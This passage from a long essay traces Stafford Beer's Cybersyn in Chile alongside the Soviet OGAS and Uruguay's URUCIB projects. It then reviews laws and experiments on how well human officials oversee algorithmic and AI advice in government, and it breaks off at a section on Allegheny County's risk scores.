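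Adams was reviewing a public lecture from February 1973 in which Beer defended the project. Beer called the tools he was building "the people's tools" and told his audience that he had designed them for Chilean workers and in consultation with them. In a passage that Medina quotes, he said of handing power downwards, "The government made their revolution about it; I find it good cybernetics."

This was a fair description of Beer's aims but not of the factories, where engineers often ignored the workers' committees and dealt with managers. Beer, who spent only a couple of weeks in Chile on most visits, may not have known this. But even an accurate account of his aims would not have answered Adams, who worried about what the tools would do for whoever controlled them.

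Herb Grosch, a computing specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, doubted that the system really existed. In a letter to *New Scientist*, he refused to believe that Beer's team could have got a new model of that size working within a few months on unfamiliar and primitive equipment. He found the whole idea beastly and thought Chile lucky that it was still only a bad dream. Grosch was known for his temper, but he knew something about Chilean computing because he had gone to Santiago in the late 1960s to advise the previous government.

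He was wrong about Cyberstride, whose provisional version produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, less than five months after Beer first landed in Santiago. He was closer to the truth about the whole system, since the simulator remained an experiment and the operations room never went into service. His doubts also count against *Qué Pasa*, because a system that was struggling to get figures out of factory managers could not control the country. The opposition had more reason to worry about what the system might become than about what it could do at the time.

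### Cyberfolk: one dial, two uses

In March 1972 Beer proposed Cyberfolk, which he also called the People's Project. It would have given meters to a representative sample of households. While a politician spoke on television, people could use the meters to signal approval or disapproval to the government or the studio. Beer believed that a government able to see discontent at once would respond to it instead of repressing it.

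According to Medina, Beer did not go into much detail about how the meters' signals would get from the home to the government. The wiring determines whether the government can only measure public opinion or can also monitor individual households. Suppose 1,000 households have meters, and 400 approve of a speech while 600 disapprove. If the signals are added together before anyone can read them, the minister learns only that approval is 40 per cent. If every household has its own line, an official can also list the addresses of the 600 that disapproved. A family using the meter cannot tell which arrangement is in place.

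Adding the signals together protects people only when the groups are large. If the government receives a separate total for each block of ten houses, and one block shows no approval, the government knows what all ten households think.

The mere possibility of tracing would also make the feedback unreliable. If half of the 600 critical households signalled approval out of fear, the reading would rise from 40 to 70 per cent. The government would seem more popular as more people came to fear it, so a minister who wanted accurate readings would have a selfish reason to make tracing impossible.

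A minister could have learned little even from an accurate reading. If approval dropped while he was talking about rationing, he could infer that viewers disliked what they heard, but not whether they wanted more rationing or less. He could also have ignored the reading. Beer's scheme gave the public a faster way to complain, but left the government to decide whether to act on the complaints.

### Who wanted the tools without the politics

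In April 1973 Beer warned that if the government took his invention apart, the pieces could become instruments of oppression. That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. Medina connects these invitations with a telex of 1 March in which Beer complained to Espejo of being in a false position. He sent the telex eight weeks before the warning, so he already knew of these governments' interest when he gave it. The invitations were probably one reason for the warning, so they cannot also count as proof that it came true.

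These governments' requests show that a government with no interest in workers' participation could find the system attractive. They are not evidence that it would have worked as an instrument of repression, and a daily index of cement output would be of little use to secret police. The requests also differ in one respect from the danger Beer warned of, which was using the tools without the rest of the design. These governments asked for systems like Chile's, and a military government could have adopted the whole model to run its own state firms.

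By Beer's account, members of opposition parties sent him letters praising Cybersyn's design but dismissing the part about workers. He received more messages in late July 1973, while staying under cover in a cottage on the coast. These said that Cybersyn was the best project of Allende's government, and that Allende's would-be successor meant to continue it without what Beer reports as the "nonsense" about worker participation. Beer does not name the senders, so we cannot tell how much authority they had. Meanwhile, General Carlos Prats, the army commander loyal to Allende, had become interested in using the operations room for military purposes.

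Allende heard about the messages, sent a car to bring Beer to Santiago, and questioned him about them. Beer then asked how far Allende expected workers to control the economy, and Allende answered, "El máximo." There is no reason to doubt that he meant it, but the people writing to Beer were already thinking about the next president, whom Allende's promise could not bind.

### The loss of patrons and Allende's last order

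Flores had protected the project from the beginning. He had used his government contacts to find resources, and he was president of the state technology institute, INTEC, and a senior manager at CORFO. CORFO changed after he moved to the cabinet. Beer writes that by the spring of 1973, an official central to CORFO's planning had twice avoided meeting him. Herman Schwember had left for the agro-industrial sector, and another leading member of the group, Enrique Farné, was busy with the car industry.

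This left Espejo in charge of a staff of about seventy, whom Beer describes as professional and politically uncommitted. Such a staff could probably have survived a change of minister better than a small circle of friends. It also had less reason to object if a new minister kept the software and dropped the workers' committees.

On 8 September 1973 Allende ordered the team to move the operations room into La Moneda, the presidential palace. Beer recalls that Allende knew none of the existing rooms was big enough and set aside one of the most important for conversion. The team finished the drawings in the next three days. Beer presents the order as a sign of commitment, but Medina finds Allende's reasons unclear and suggests that he may have been ready to try anything to regain control of the country. Her reading seems more likely, because a second truckers' strike was in its seventh week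 and the room had never been in regular use.

The move would also have put the operations room, the project's best-known part, in La Moneda, the presidential palace. Beer had hoped that workers' committees would one day use rooms like it, but few committees could have entered the palace.

### The coup and the weaknesses that came before it

Allende gave his last radio broadcast shortly after nine on the morning of 11 September. Air force jets were firing rockets at the palace by noon, and he was dead by two o'clock. Beer was in London that day, lecturing to a Liberal Party group, and learned the news from a newspaper placard.

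The operations room stood elsewhere in Santiago and survived the attack. Medina reports that military officers tried several times to understand the project's theory and technology, and dismantled the room when they failed. The new regime would have had good reason to keep the software and the room if they had been a ready-made tool for controlling people. The officers' failure suggests that the equipment was of little use without the engineers who understood it, since no safeguard in the design kept it out of the dictatorship's hands.

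People often asked Beer why his model did not allow for the forces that overthrew the government. He replied that one might as well complain that a human being "cannot adapt to a bullet through the heart". On the coup, he was right. It would have ended an excellent information system as quickly as a bad one, so the end of the project is no evidence about its quality.

Cybersyn had problems that were visible before the September coup. Figures arrived late, some alerts skipped the recovery period, and some factories lost interest when their interventor left. Medina adds a more basic problem, which is that the models followed the flow of materials and goods while the government's troubles increasingly came from inflation, hoarding, party quarrels and strikes. Workers were also more than a factor of production, since they could criticise and oppose the state.

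Workers' control could also have ended without a coup. Allende's term was due to run until 1976, but by April 1973 the core group had concluded that the government would not last into 1974. If the July messages were sincere, a successor who took office peacefully would have kept the monitoring and discarded workers' control. Beer had no means of preventing this, because participation depended on what the government of the day wanted.

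He did prepare for a coup by arranging three systems of coded messages with three groups in Chile, each disguised as casual correspondence to get past the censors. One failed completely, one worked briefly, and the third lasted much longer, until it grew too complicated to use. The codes protected contact between people, but there is no sign of a comparable plan for the factories' data.

Critics called the undertaking politically naive. Beer answers that all political acts are naive, because everyone involved in a crisis acts on a picture that leaves out too much. He cites the British government's handling of the 1956 Suez crisis, among other examples. He is probably right about Suez, but other governments' naivety does not make his own plan realistic.

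His main lesson from Chile was to "act fast". He later proposed rapid work in four other countries, and in each case the expected crisis broke before he could start, which he took as confirmation of the need for speed. The experience in the Chilean factories partly contradicts this lesson. Building a model with a suspicious workers' committee takes time, and engineers in a hurry had a good reason to talk to the manager instead. Speed got the telex network running in time for the October strike, but it probably also reduced the participation that was supposed to make the project different.

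### Popper's question

In 1977 the management scientist Patrick Rivett asked of Beer's approach, "Who controls the controller?" The philosopher Karl Popper had already given a reason to start with that question. He thought people should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking "Who should rule?", because any answer to that leaves them exposed if the ruler turns out badly.

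This suggests an objection to giving Beer's model to any government. A system for watching an economy will outlast the people who ordered it, so we should judge it by what the worst likely successor could do with it, and Allende's good intentions matter little.

Thomas quotes Popper's question, but he defends the government partly by citing Allende's record as a democrat. Allende sat in the Senate from 1945 to 1970 and lost three presidential elections before he won one. This record explains why he was fit to hold the tool, but it does not answer the objection because it returns to the question of who should rule.

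A better reply starts from Popper's wording, which covers incompetent rulers as well as bad ones. A government that does not know which of its factories have stopped can do great damage without meaning to, so withholding information from it has risks too. Few people would deny a ministry telephones just because a dictator might one day use them.

Protection can be left to courts, elections and a free press, rather than built into the software, only while the government respects those institutions. Chile had all three in 1972, and *Ercilla* and *Qué Pasa* could print what they liked about Beer. After the coup of 11 September 1973, these institutions could no longer provide that protection, and the only safeguard left was the limit on what data the system had already collected.

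The objection therefore justifies collecting as little data as the task needs, especially about people, but not denying every government a way to monitor its own factories. By that standard, Cyberstride was fairly safe, apart from the absenteeism figures, but Cyberfolk would have been dangerous under any government if it had used a separate line to each house.

### OGAS: a network the ministries would not share

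The Soviet Union had considered a far larger network. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, the National Automated System for Computation and Information Processing, in 1962. He wanted one computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other major cities and up to 20,000 terminals in places that mattered to the economy, all connected through the existing telephone system so that any terminal could communicate with any other. He also wanted the network to handle electronic payments, as a step towards an economy without money.

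Glushkov estimated that if planners went on working by hand, the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980, or by about 23 per cent a year. He put the cost of the network at no less than 100 billion roubles and expected it to save five times as much over the first fifteen years. On 1 October 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to fund it. The Communist Party congress of 1971 endorsed only an expansion of local computer systems.

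Rivalry between departments explains much of the refusal. The project came under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. Similarly, an earlier plan by Anatoly Kitov had failed in 1959 because the military did not want to share information with civilian planners.

A ministry stood to lose control over what the planners knew. Suppose the textile ministry reports its mills' capacity to the planners once a year. It can understate the figure, receive an easier target and keep some machines in reserve. If the mills instead report through a network that the statisticians run, the planners can check the ministry's figure against the mills' own. The statisticians also gain staff, money and influence with the leadership. A computer inside the ministry poses none of these threats, which may be why local systems went ahead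 when the national network did not.

A second explanation is that party leaders feared automatic planning would weaken their own hold on the economy. Some Soviet liberals had the opposite objection to OGAS, that it involved too much central control. Both explanations for the refusal could be true, since leaders with their own doubts would have been slower to overrule a hostile minister.

Foreign observers took the Soviet plans seriously. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that a full Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the country a tremendous advantage in production. He was alarmed by a system that nobody had yet got to work, as the editors of *Qué Pasa* were a decade later.

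### URUCIB: the software without the model

In the 1980s a group of Uruguayan engineers and statisticians led by Víctor Ganón approached Beer about a cybernetic project for their government. The resulting system, URUCIB, served the office of President Julio María Sanguinetti, who had been elected as the country's military dictatorship was ending. URUCIB used Cyberfilter, a successor to Cyberstride that ran on microcomputers and used the same Bayesian forecasting method.

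URUCIB has a better record than Cybersyn of influencing decisions. Espejo, whose students had helped to write the new software, concluded from Ganón's book about the project that discussions at URUCIB's management centre had influenced national decisions, and probably decisions in state companies too. Sanguinetti's support was important and, Espejo thought, perhaps unique for a cybernetic project. There is no similar record of decisions influenced by Cybersyn's operations room in Santiago.

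Espejo could not find any evidence in the book that the viable system model had been used to reorganise the government or its companies. He told Ganón in 2019 that without such work URUCIB was an information system for executives, and did nothing to balance power between the government and the companies. Cybersyn's design had at least given firms a recovery period. Beer had lost interest in URUCIB for much the same reason.

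URUCIB is the closest test of Beer's warning that a partly adopted system could become an instrument of oppression. Nothing in Espejo's account suggests that this happened. The project gave better figures to an elected president, though a dictatorship might have used the same software differently. Espejo complains that it missed a chance to change how Uruguay's institutions worked, a much milder outcome than Beer had predicted.

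### What three unlike cases can establish

| | Cybersyn | OGAS | URUCIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government** | Elected, with powerful enemies | One-party state | Elected, after a dictatorship |
| **Purpose** | Managing nationalised firms with local autonomy | Planning the whole economy | Informing the president |
| **What people used** | Telex network and daily reports | Local systems, with no national network | Forecasting software and a management centre |
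| **What limited it** | Reluctant managers, then the coup | Rival ministries and a wary leadership | A narrower aim than Beer's |

Three cases are enough to disprove a general rule. The Soviet Union's OGAS lost its funding before engineers could try out the full network, so its failure is hard to blame on unready technology. It also shows that even a powerful state cannot always impose a shared information system. Uruguay's URUCIB shows that Beer's tools do not have to become oppressive when a government separates them from his theory.

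Three cases that differ in at least four ways are too few to show which difference mattered most. URUCIB had a supportive president, but it also had cheap microcomputers, a small country to serve and a modest goal, and any of these could explain its success. The sample is also unusual, because people remember these projects for their ambition or dramatic history. Historians have not studied the hundreds of more ordinary government databases that might be better evidence.

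In all three countries, computers met the least resistance where they left existing authority in place. Soviet ministries could keep local systems to themselves, Chilean managers welcomed a free telex, and Uruguay's president received a tool for the job he already had. The parts that would have moved information or authority to someone else stalled.

### Medina's five lessons and the dissent

Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, draws five lessons from Cybersyn for governments that use software and large amounts of data to regulate. She treats the history as a thought experiment and grants that parts of her argument are speculative, since nobody knows how the system would have worked in the long run. The record supports some of the lessons much better than others:

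1. **The state matters.** This has the broadest support. Allende's CORFO and Sanguinetti's office used the same forecasting method for very different ends, and the Soviet state's internal rivalries stopped OGAS before the technology could.
2. **Older technologies have value.** Telex machines that had sat in storage since the 1960s did more for the government than the simulator or the operations room. The lesson has limits, because the shortage of computer time also made Cyberstride's reports late.
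3. **Privacy protection prevents abuse and preserves freedom.** The Chilean evidence here is thin. Cyberstride dealt in factory totals and Cyberfolk never went into general use, so there was no abuse for privacy rules to prevent. The case for the lesson rests on reasoning about what the household meters would have made possible.
4. **Algorithmic transparency is important.** A hidden setting in Cyberstride could decide whether a manager heard of a fault on the first day or the second. Openness about the data might also have taken some of the force out of the "secret plan" story. But managers who understood the figures perfectly well still ignored them when they came late.
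5. **People should think about social and technical arrangements together, instead of looking for a technological fix.** The factories bear this out. A rule about whom to alert first protected their autonomy, and the staff could break it without touching the software.

Adams would presumably have found the list too mild. If a tool strengthens whoever is in charge, privacy rules and published code make it more respectable without changing who benefits. His objection is strongest where a government can rewrite the rules at will. In a country with working courts, limits on what officials may collect can restrain them, which his argument underrates.

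Ganón and Espejo had a more practical disagreement about the fifth lesson. Ganón suggested that Beer's emphasis on balancing the variety of the centre against that of local units could have turned the model into an ideology. Espejo denied this, and argued that an information system alone may make a society more efficient without making it more effective. Both men were defending their life's work. But Ganón had got a president to use his system, and had done so by leaving out most of the organisational reform that Espejo and Medina consider essential. Whether that was a better use of the technology depends on whether the system was meant to inform the president or to give the companies under him more control over their own affairs.

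## Experiments on officials who review algorithmic advice

Nobody in Chile measured whether factory managers could tell a true warning from a false one. Laws on AI in government now depend on officials being able to do this, and researchers have tested whether people can by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong.

### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include many of the tools that public authorities use to decide on benefits, asylum claims and job applications. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, the company supplying such a system has to deliver it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

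- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

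The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but it does not limit how many cases an official must review in a day. Another article requires the authority using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the duty concerning automation bias falls on the supplier. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that focusing on the supplier does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can include a warning in the manual but cannot control the backlog in a benefits office.

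Public authorities do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses that matter most in government. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems already in service by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly. The same law softened a duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them learn about it.

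The current US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the tool or get a waiver from its chief AI officer. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace these rules and the Biden administration's version to the same decade of advocacy by academics, industry and civil society.

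### When a review takes a tool outside the rules

Whether the safeguards apply depends largely on the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies on how to apply those words to recruitment. Under its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), software that summarises applications or recommends rejecting someone is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and justifies the decision from them. If officials just approve the software's output, the safeguards apply regardless of the written procedure.

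This distinction is sensible, and stricter than asking whether a human signed the form. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a summary or recommendation can weigh heavily on a hiring decision and still escape the safeguards. This is hard to rule out, because OPM's test requires that the official would have reached the same result from the source documents alone, and no case file can establish that. To find out, an agency would have to run an experiment in which some officials receive the documents without the AI's summary, and compare their decisions with those of officials who receive both.

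Classification has already affected which systems need the OMB safeguards, which agencies had to put in place by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from service. It also reports that the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and that the Department of Energy did the same with two office assistants. The new labels may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights, but they also removed the duty to apply the safeguards.

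In September 2026 a new directive at the Department of Homeland Security went further and let its chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions. The lawyer Tom Bowman said in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the department presumably still has to meet OMB's conditions where they apply, including a written risk assessment, yearly renewal and a public summary. The department's own ban on improper mass surveillance seems less protected, since Bowman found no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date for a waiver of it.

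### Counting what a review changes

Reviewers use advice well when they accept a correct answer, over-rely on it when they accept a wrong one, and under-rely on it when they overturn a correct one. To tell these apart, researchers must know the right answer to every case, so they use old cases with known outcomes or write new cases and plant errors in the advice.

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 of them wrong. Officials review every decision:

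| | Official accepts | Official overturns |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (950 cases) | 931 | 19 |
| AI is wrong (50 cases) | 35 | 15 |

The officials have corrected 15 errors, but 35 remain and they have added 19 of their own. That makes 54 wrong decisions, four more than there would have been without review.

These officials are much better than chance at finding mistakes. If they had overturned 34 decisions at random, they could have expected to correct fewer than two errors and end up with about 81 in total. They still make the result worse because the AI's correct answers outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small rate of wrongful overturning adds many errors.

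Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct answers that they overturn. Review reduces errors if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*), that is, if *e* is greater than *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*). Here *c* is 0.30 and *w* is 0.02, so review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than 6.25 per cent of cases.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Errors after review |
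|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |

Review by the same officials helps when the system is poor but does harm when it is good, so an agency that tested its reviewers on last year's software cannot assume that the result holds for this year's.

A count of errors treats all mistakes as equal, which they seldom are. If the 15 corrections restored benefits to families who had been cut off, and the 19 new errors were small overpayments, most people would accept 54 errors instead of 50. The count also doesn't show how officials would do without the AI. If they would get 120 of the claims wrong on their own, officials using the AI make far fewer errors than officials alone, but slightly more than the AI alone. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first comparison, and a critic could cite the second. Only a study that measures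 the officials alone, the AI alone and the two together can settle both.

Researchers also have to find out whether the advice caused an error, since a reviewer might have made the same mistake without it. They can randomly assign some people to work without advice, or they can ask everyone for an answer before showing the advice and see who changes their mind. The second method shows who switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but it also changes behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

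### Automation bias and selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc brought these questions into the study of public administration with three experiments in the Netherlands, described in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other information that could contradict it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

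In the first study, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. These results rule out only a special deference to machines, though they are often taken as evidence against automation bias. If participants trusted bad predictions from both sources equally, the comparison would show no difference, but that trust would still be a problem in a real office.

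The second study also tested for selective adherence by varying whether the advice matched an ethnic stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow advice that did, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a person or a machine. Officials who follow advice selectively in this way can look properly sceptical because they reject some of it, but their scepticism protects only some of the people they judge.

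The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, the group the theory concerns, and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in training or in how careful they are when a researcher is watching. The study cannot separate these explanations, so selective adherence among officials remains possible, with one good experiment finding the effect and another finding none.

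### A test with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the test in full, and an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the method.

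The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks: add up numbers for five minutes, and decide how much to repay of a loan that had tripled in value. They used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality in predicting who would do well, and strongly favoured men. The "fair" kind used neither.

Then 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair adviser and a third had the generic one. All participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Those with the generic adviser learned beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

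Overseers who received advice from the generic adviser were as likely to follow it as those in the other group were to follow the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination it recommended. Overseers followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 50 per cent agreement expected from choosing between two applicants at random. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

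Fair advice reduced bias against women, though the EU Policy Lab (2025) stresses that it did not eliminate it. It did not reduce bias over nationality. Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians, and some overrode the fair adviser to act on such preferences. In this case, human oversight partly undid a safeguard that the designers had built into the software.

The overseers may have been acting rationally. In the researchers' measurements, the generic advisers were right about 91 per cent of the time and the fair ones about 85 per cent, so someone who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow a generic adviser even though it discriminated. Both figures may be too high, because they come from a small dataset with no separate test on new applicants. Part of what looks like automation bias may have been people accepting some discrimination in order to earn more, and a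 warning about bias would not change that motive. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

The experiment did not measure the effect of the warning, because everyone with the generic adviser received it. The discrimination might have been worse without the warning. The result does show that awareness, which Article 14 requires suppliers to make possible, was not enough to prevent it.

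### Professionals advised by a language model

Language models produce fluent explanations, which may make their wrong answers harder to reject than a score with no explanation. The best evidence comes from doctors, who, like benefits officials, must work from incomplete files and are accountable for their judgements.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

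Doctors with sound recommendations scored 85 per cent on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the flawed recommendations did not lower scores on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the cases with planted errors must have been about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, and they had much more training than most officials are likely to get. But the trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice but not whether doctors would do better with no advice.

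A second trial did include such a group. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases and asked them to decide how to manage each patient's treatment. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The advice helped the doctors, but the trial does not show that their review improved on it, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

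Both trials used models that are now well out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes on cases like these, so a reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct advice that they could wrongly change. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, though neither trial tested this.

### Where review helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it tended to outperform both when the people were better.

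In one study they discuss, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. For every 1,000 photographs, human review reduced the AI's errors from 270 to 100. With fake hotel reviews, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

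People who know a subject well are probably better at judging when to trust themselves. That suggests using human reviewers where they have information the software lacks, such as from a conversation with the claimant or a document that nobody has scanned, instead of asking them to repeat the software's work on the same data. An official who knows that a claimant's address is a women's refuge can correct an error that the score alone would not reveal. Most experiments give people and the AI the same information, so they leave out what may be the best reason to have a human reviewer. These experiments may well underestimate the value of review in offices where officials still meet the public.

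### Green's case for institutional oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and drew a harsher conclusion from the experiments. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies also do harm, because the promise of human review makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and shifts blame for errors to the reviewing official, away from the agency that bought the software and the company that sold it.

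Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all before they adopt one, and to show evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public, or a body answerable to it, would then review that justification and could refuse approval. The benefits office could not just assert that officials will catch mistakes. It would have to run a trial, and a result of 54 errors instead of 50 would count against it.

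One objection is that institutions have weaknesses too. An agency that wants a tool would write the case for it, and the American record of reclassified uses and broad waivers suggests that agencies can often get around a demanding rule. Green's answer is the second stage, in which outsiders decide, but few citizens will read a technical justification for a benefits algorithm, while the supplier certainly will. Another objection is that delay prolongs the existing procedure's mistakes. If that procedure gets 120 of every 1,000 claims wrong and the proposed system would get 54 wrong, a year of deliberation means 66 more wrong decisions for every 1,000 claims decided that year.

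Approval in advance also cannot deal with a claimant whose situation nobody foresaw. Officials would therefore still need the power and the time to depart from the software. This objection counts only against a crude version of Green's argument, since he does not propose to abolish individual review. His proposal is most convincing as a rule about evidence, because it is hard to see why a government should rely on a safeguard it has never tested.

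### Control before the harm, oversight afterwards

Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during a system's use to prevent failure. "Oversight" means either policy and governance, or reviewing what the system has done to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid them in future. The two overlap because someone who watches a system to prevent harm needs a control to do so.

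In the benefits office, controls include a spending limit that the software cannot exceed and an official who has to make a real decision before any payment goes out. Oversight includes a monthly audit and an appeal that gets a claimant their money back. The official must be able to understand the case and act in time. The appeal works only if the harm is reversible, so it cannot fully help a claimant who was evicted after losing a month's benefit.

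Oversight after the fact can achieve more than the example of the 1,000 claims suggests. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from one faulty rule about part-time earnings. An auditor who re-examines 200 of the claims, chosen at random, can expect to find about ten errors, six of them caused by this rule. Correcting the rule would reduce the errors in the next 1,000 claims from 50 to 20, a much larger reduction than the officials achieved by reviewing claims one by one. The 30 people already affected would benefit only if someone also rechecked the old claims. The auditor must also be able to recognise an error, and Manheim and Homewood treat this ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs.

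They want developers to document the risk each measure addresses, what the people involved do, the conditions it needs, how it could fail and when someone will review it. Stating only that there is a "human in the loop" would not be enough. They also accept that there may be no adequate method for some systems, and that it is honest to say so in those cases.

Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In Manheim and Homewood's example of a production line with a human quality inspector, the inspection is a control if the system includes the inspector, and oversight if the system is only the machinery. They concede that management decides which description to use. An agency could therefore give an ineffective check a more impressive name without changing the check itself. The law also uses the terms differently, since Article 14 puts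 a stop button under the heading of oversight.

Still, the distinction is useful for asking when a person can act and whether the harm will already have happened by then. A quarterly audit is quite different from an official who can stop a wrongful eviction, and an agency that promises "oversight" should state in its documents which it means.

### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments took less than a working day, and the planted errors were far more common than an agency would tolerate. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the recommendations shown to the group given flawed advice were wrong. Errors that frequent give doctors good reason to stay suspicious, but an official who has just accepted thirty correct answers in a row may have stopped checking. Such trials could therefore underestimate how much officials over-rely on algorithmic advice in ordinary work.

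Workload matters too. Doctors using GPT-4 took about two extra minutes per case, which is easy to spare in an experiment, but an official with 60 cases a day would need two extra hours. Participants in experiments also tend to see the advice when they make the decision, so the experiments could not have detected the problem in Chile, where managers ignored reports that arrived late and described faults they already knew about.

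A participant in an experiment who overrides good advice loses at most a few euros, but an official who does so has to explain the decision to a superior. An official who follows the software can point out that everybody does. This pushes officials towards accepting the advice even when they privately doubt it. Political pressure could make them either more or less willing to accept it. Civil servants who had just lived through the Dutch scandal had good reason to be careful about discrimination, but a minister who had promised to be tough on fraud might make the same people readier to accept an accusation.

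A single session can't show what months of use would do. Officials might learn which kinds of claim the software gets wrong and become much better at correcting it. They might also lose the skill of deciding claims themselves, because they would practise less. Both could happen in the same office if experienced staff learned the software's faults while new recruits never learned to decide claims on their own.

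An agency could find out by running a year-long trial within its normal work. It could add made-up claims with known answers to officials' queues, and hide the software's advice on a random share of real claims. Officials might recognise the made-up claims. A staff union might also see them as a way of grading its members, and officials who thought so would review more carefully than usual during the trial. If the advice is good, claimants whose files lack it would get worse decisions.

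## Case records of scoring systems used by governments

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving the staff of its child abuse hotline a computer-generated risk score for the families that people called about. A software fault made some of the scores wrong while the staff were deciding real cases, which created an accidental trial of how they responded to errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the staff's decisions with the scores they should have seen.

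### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

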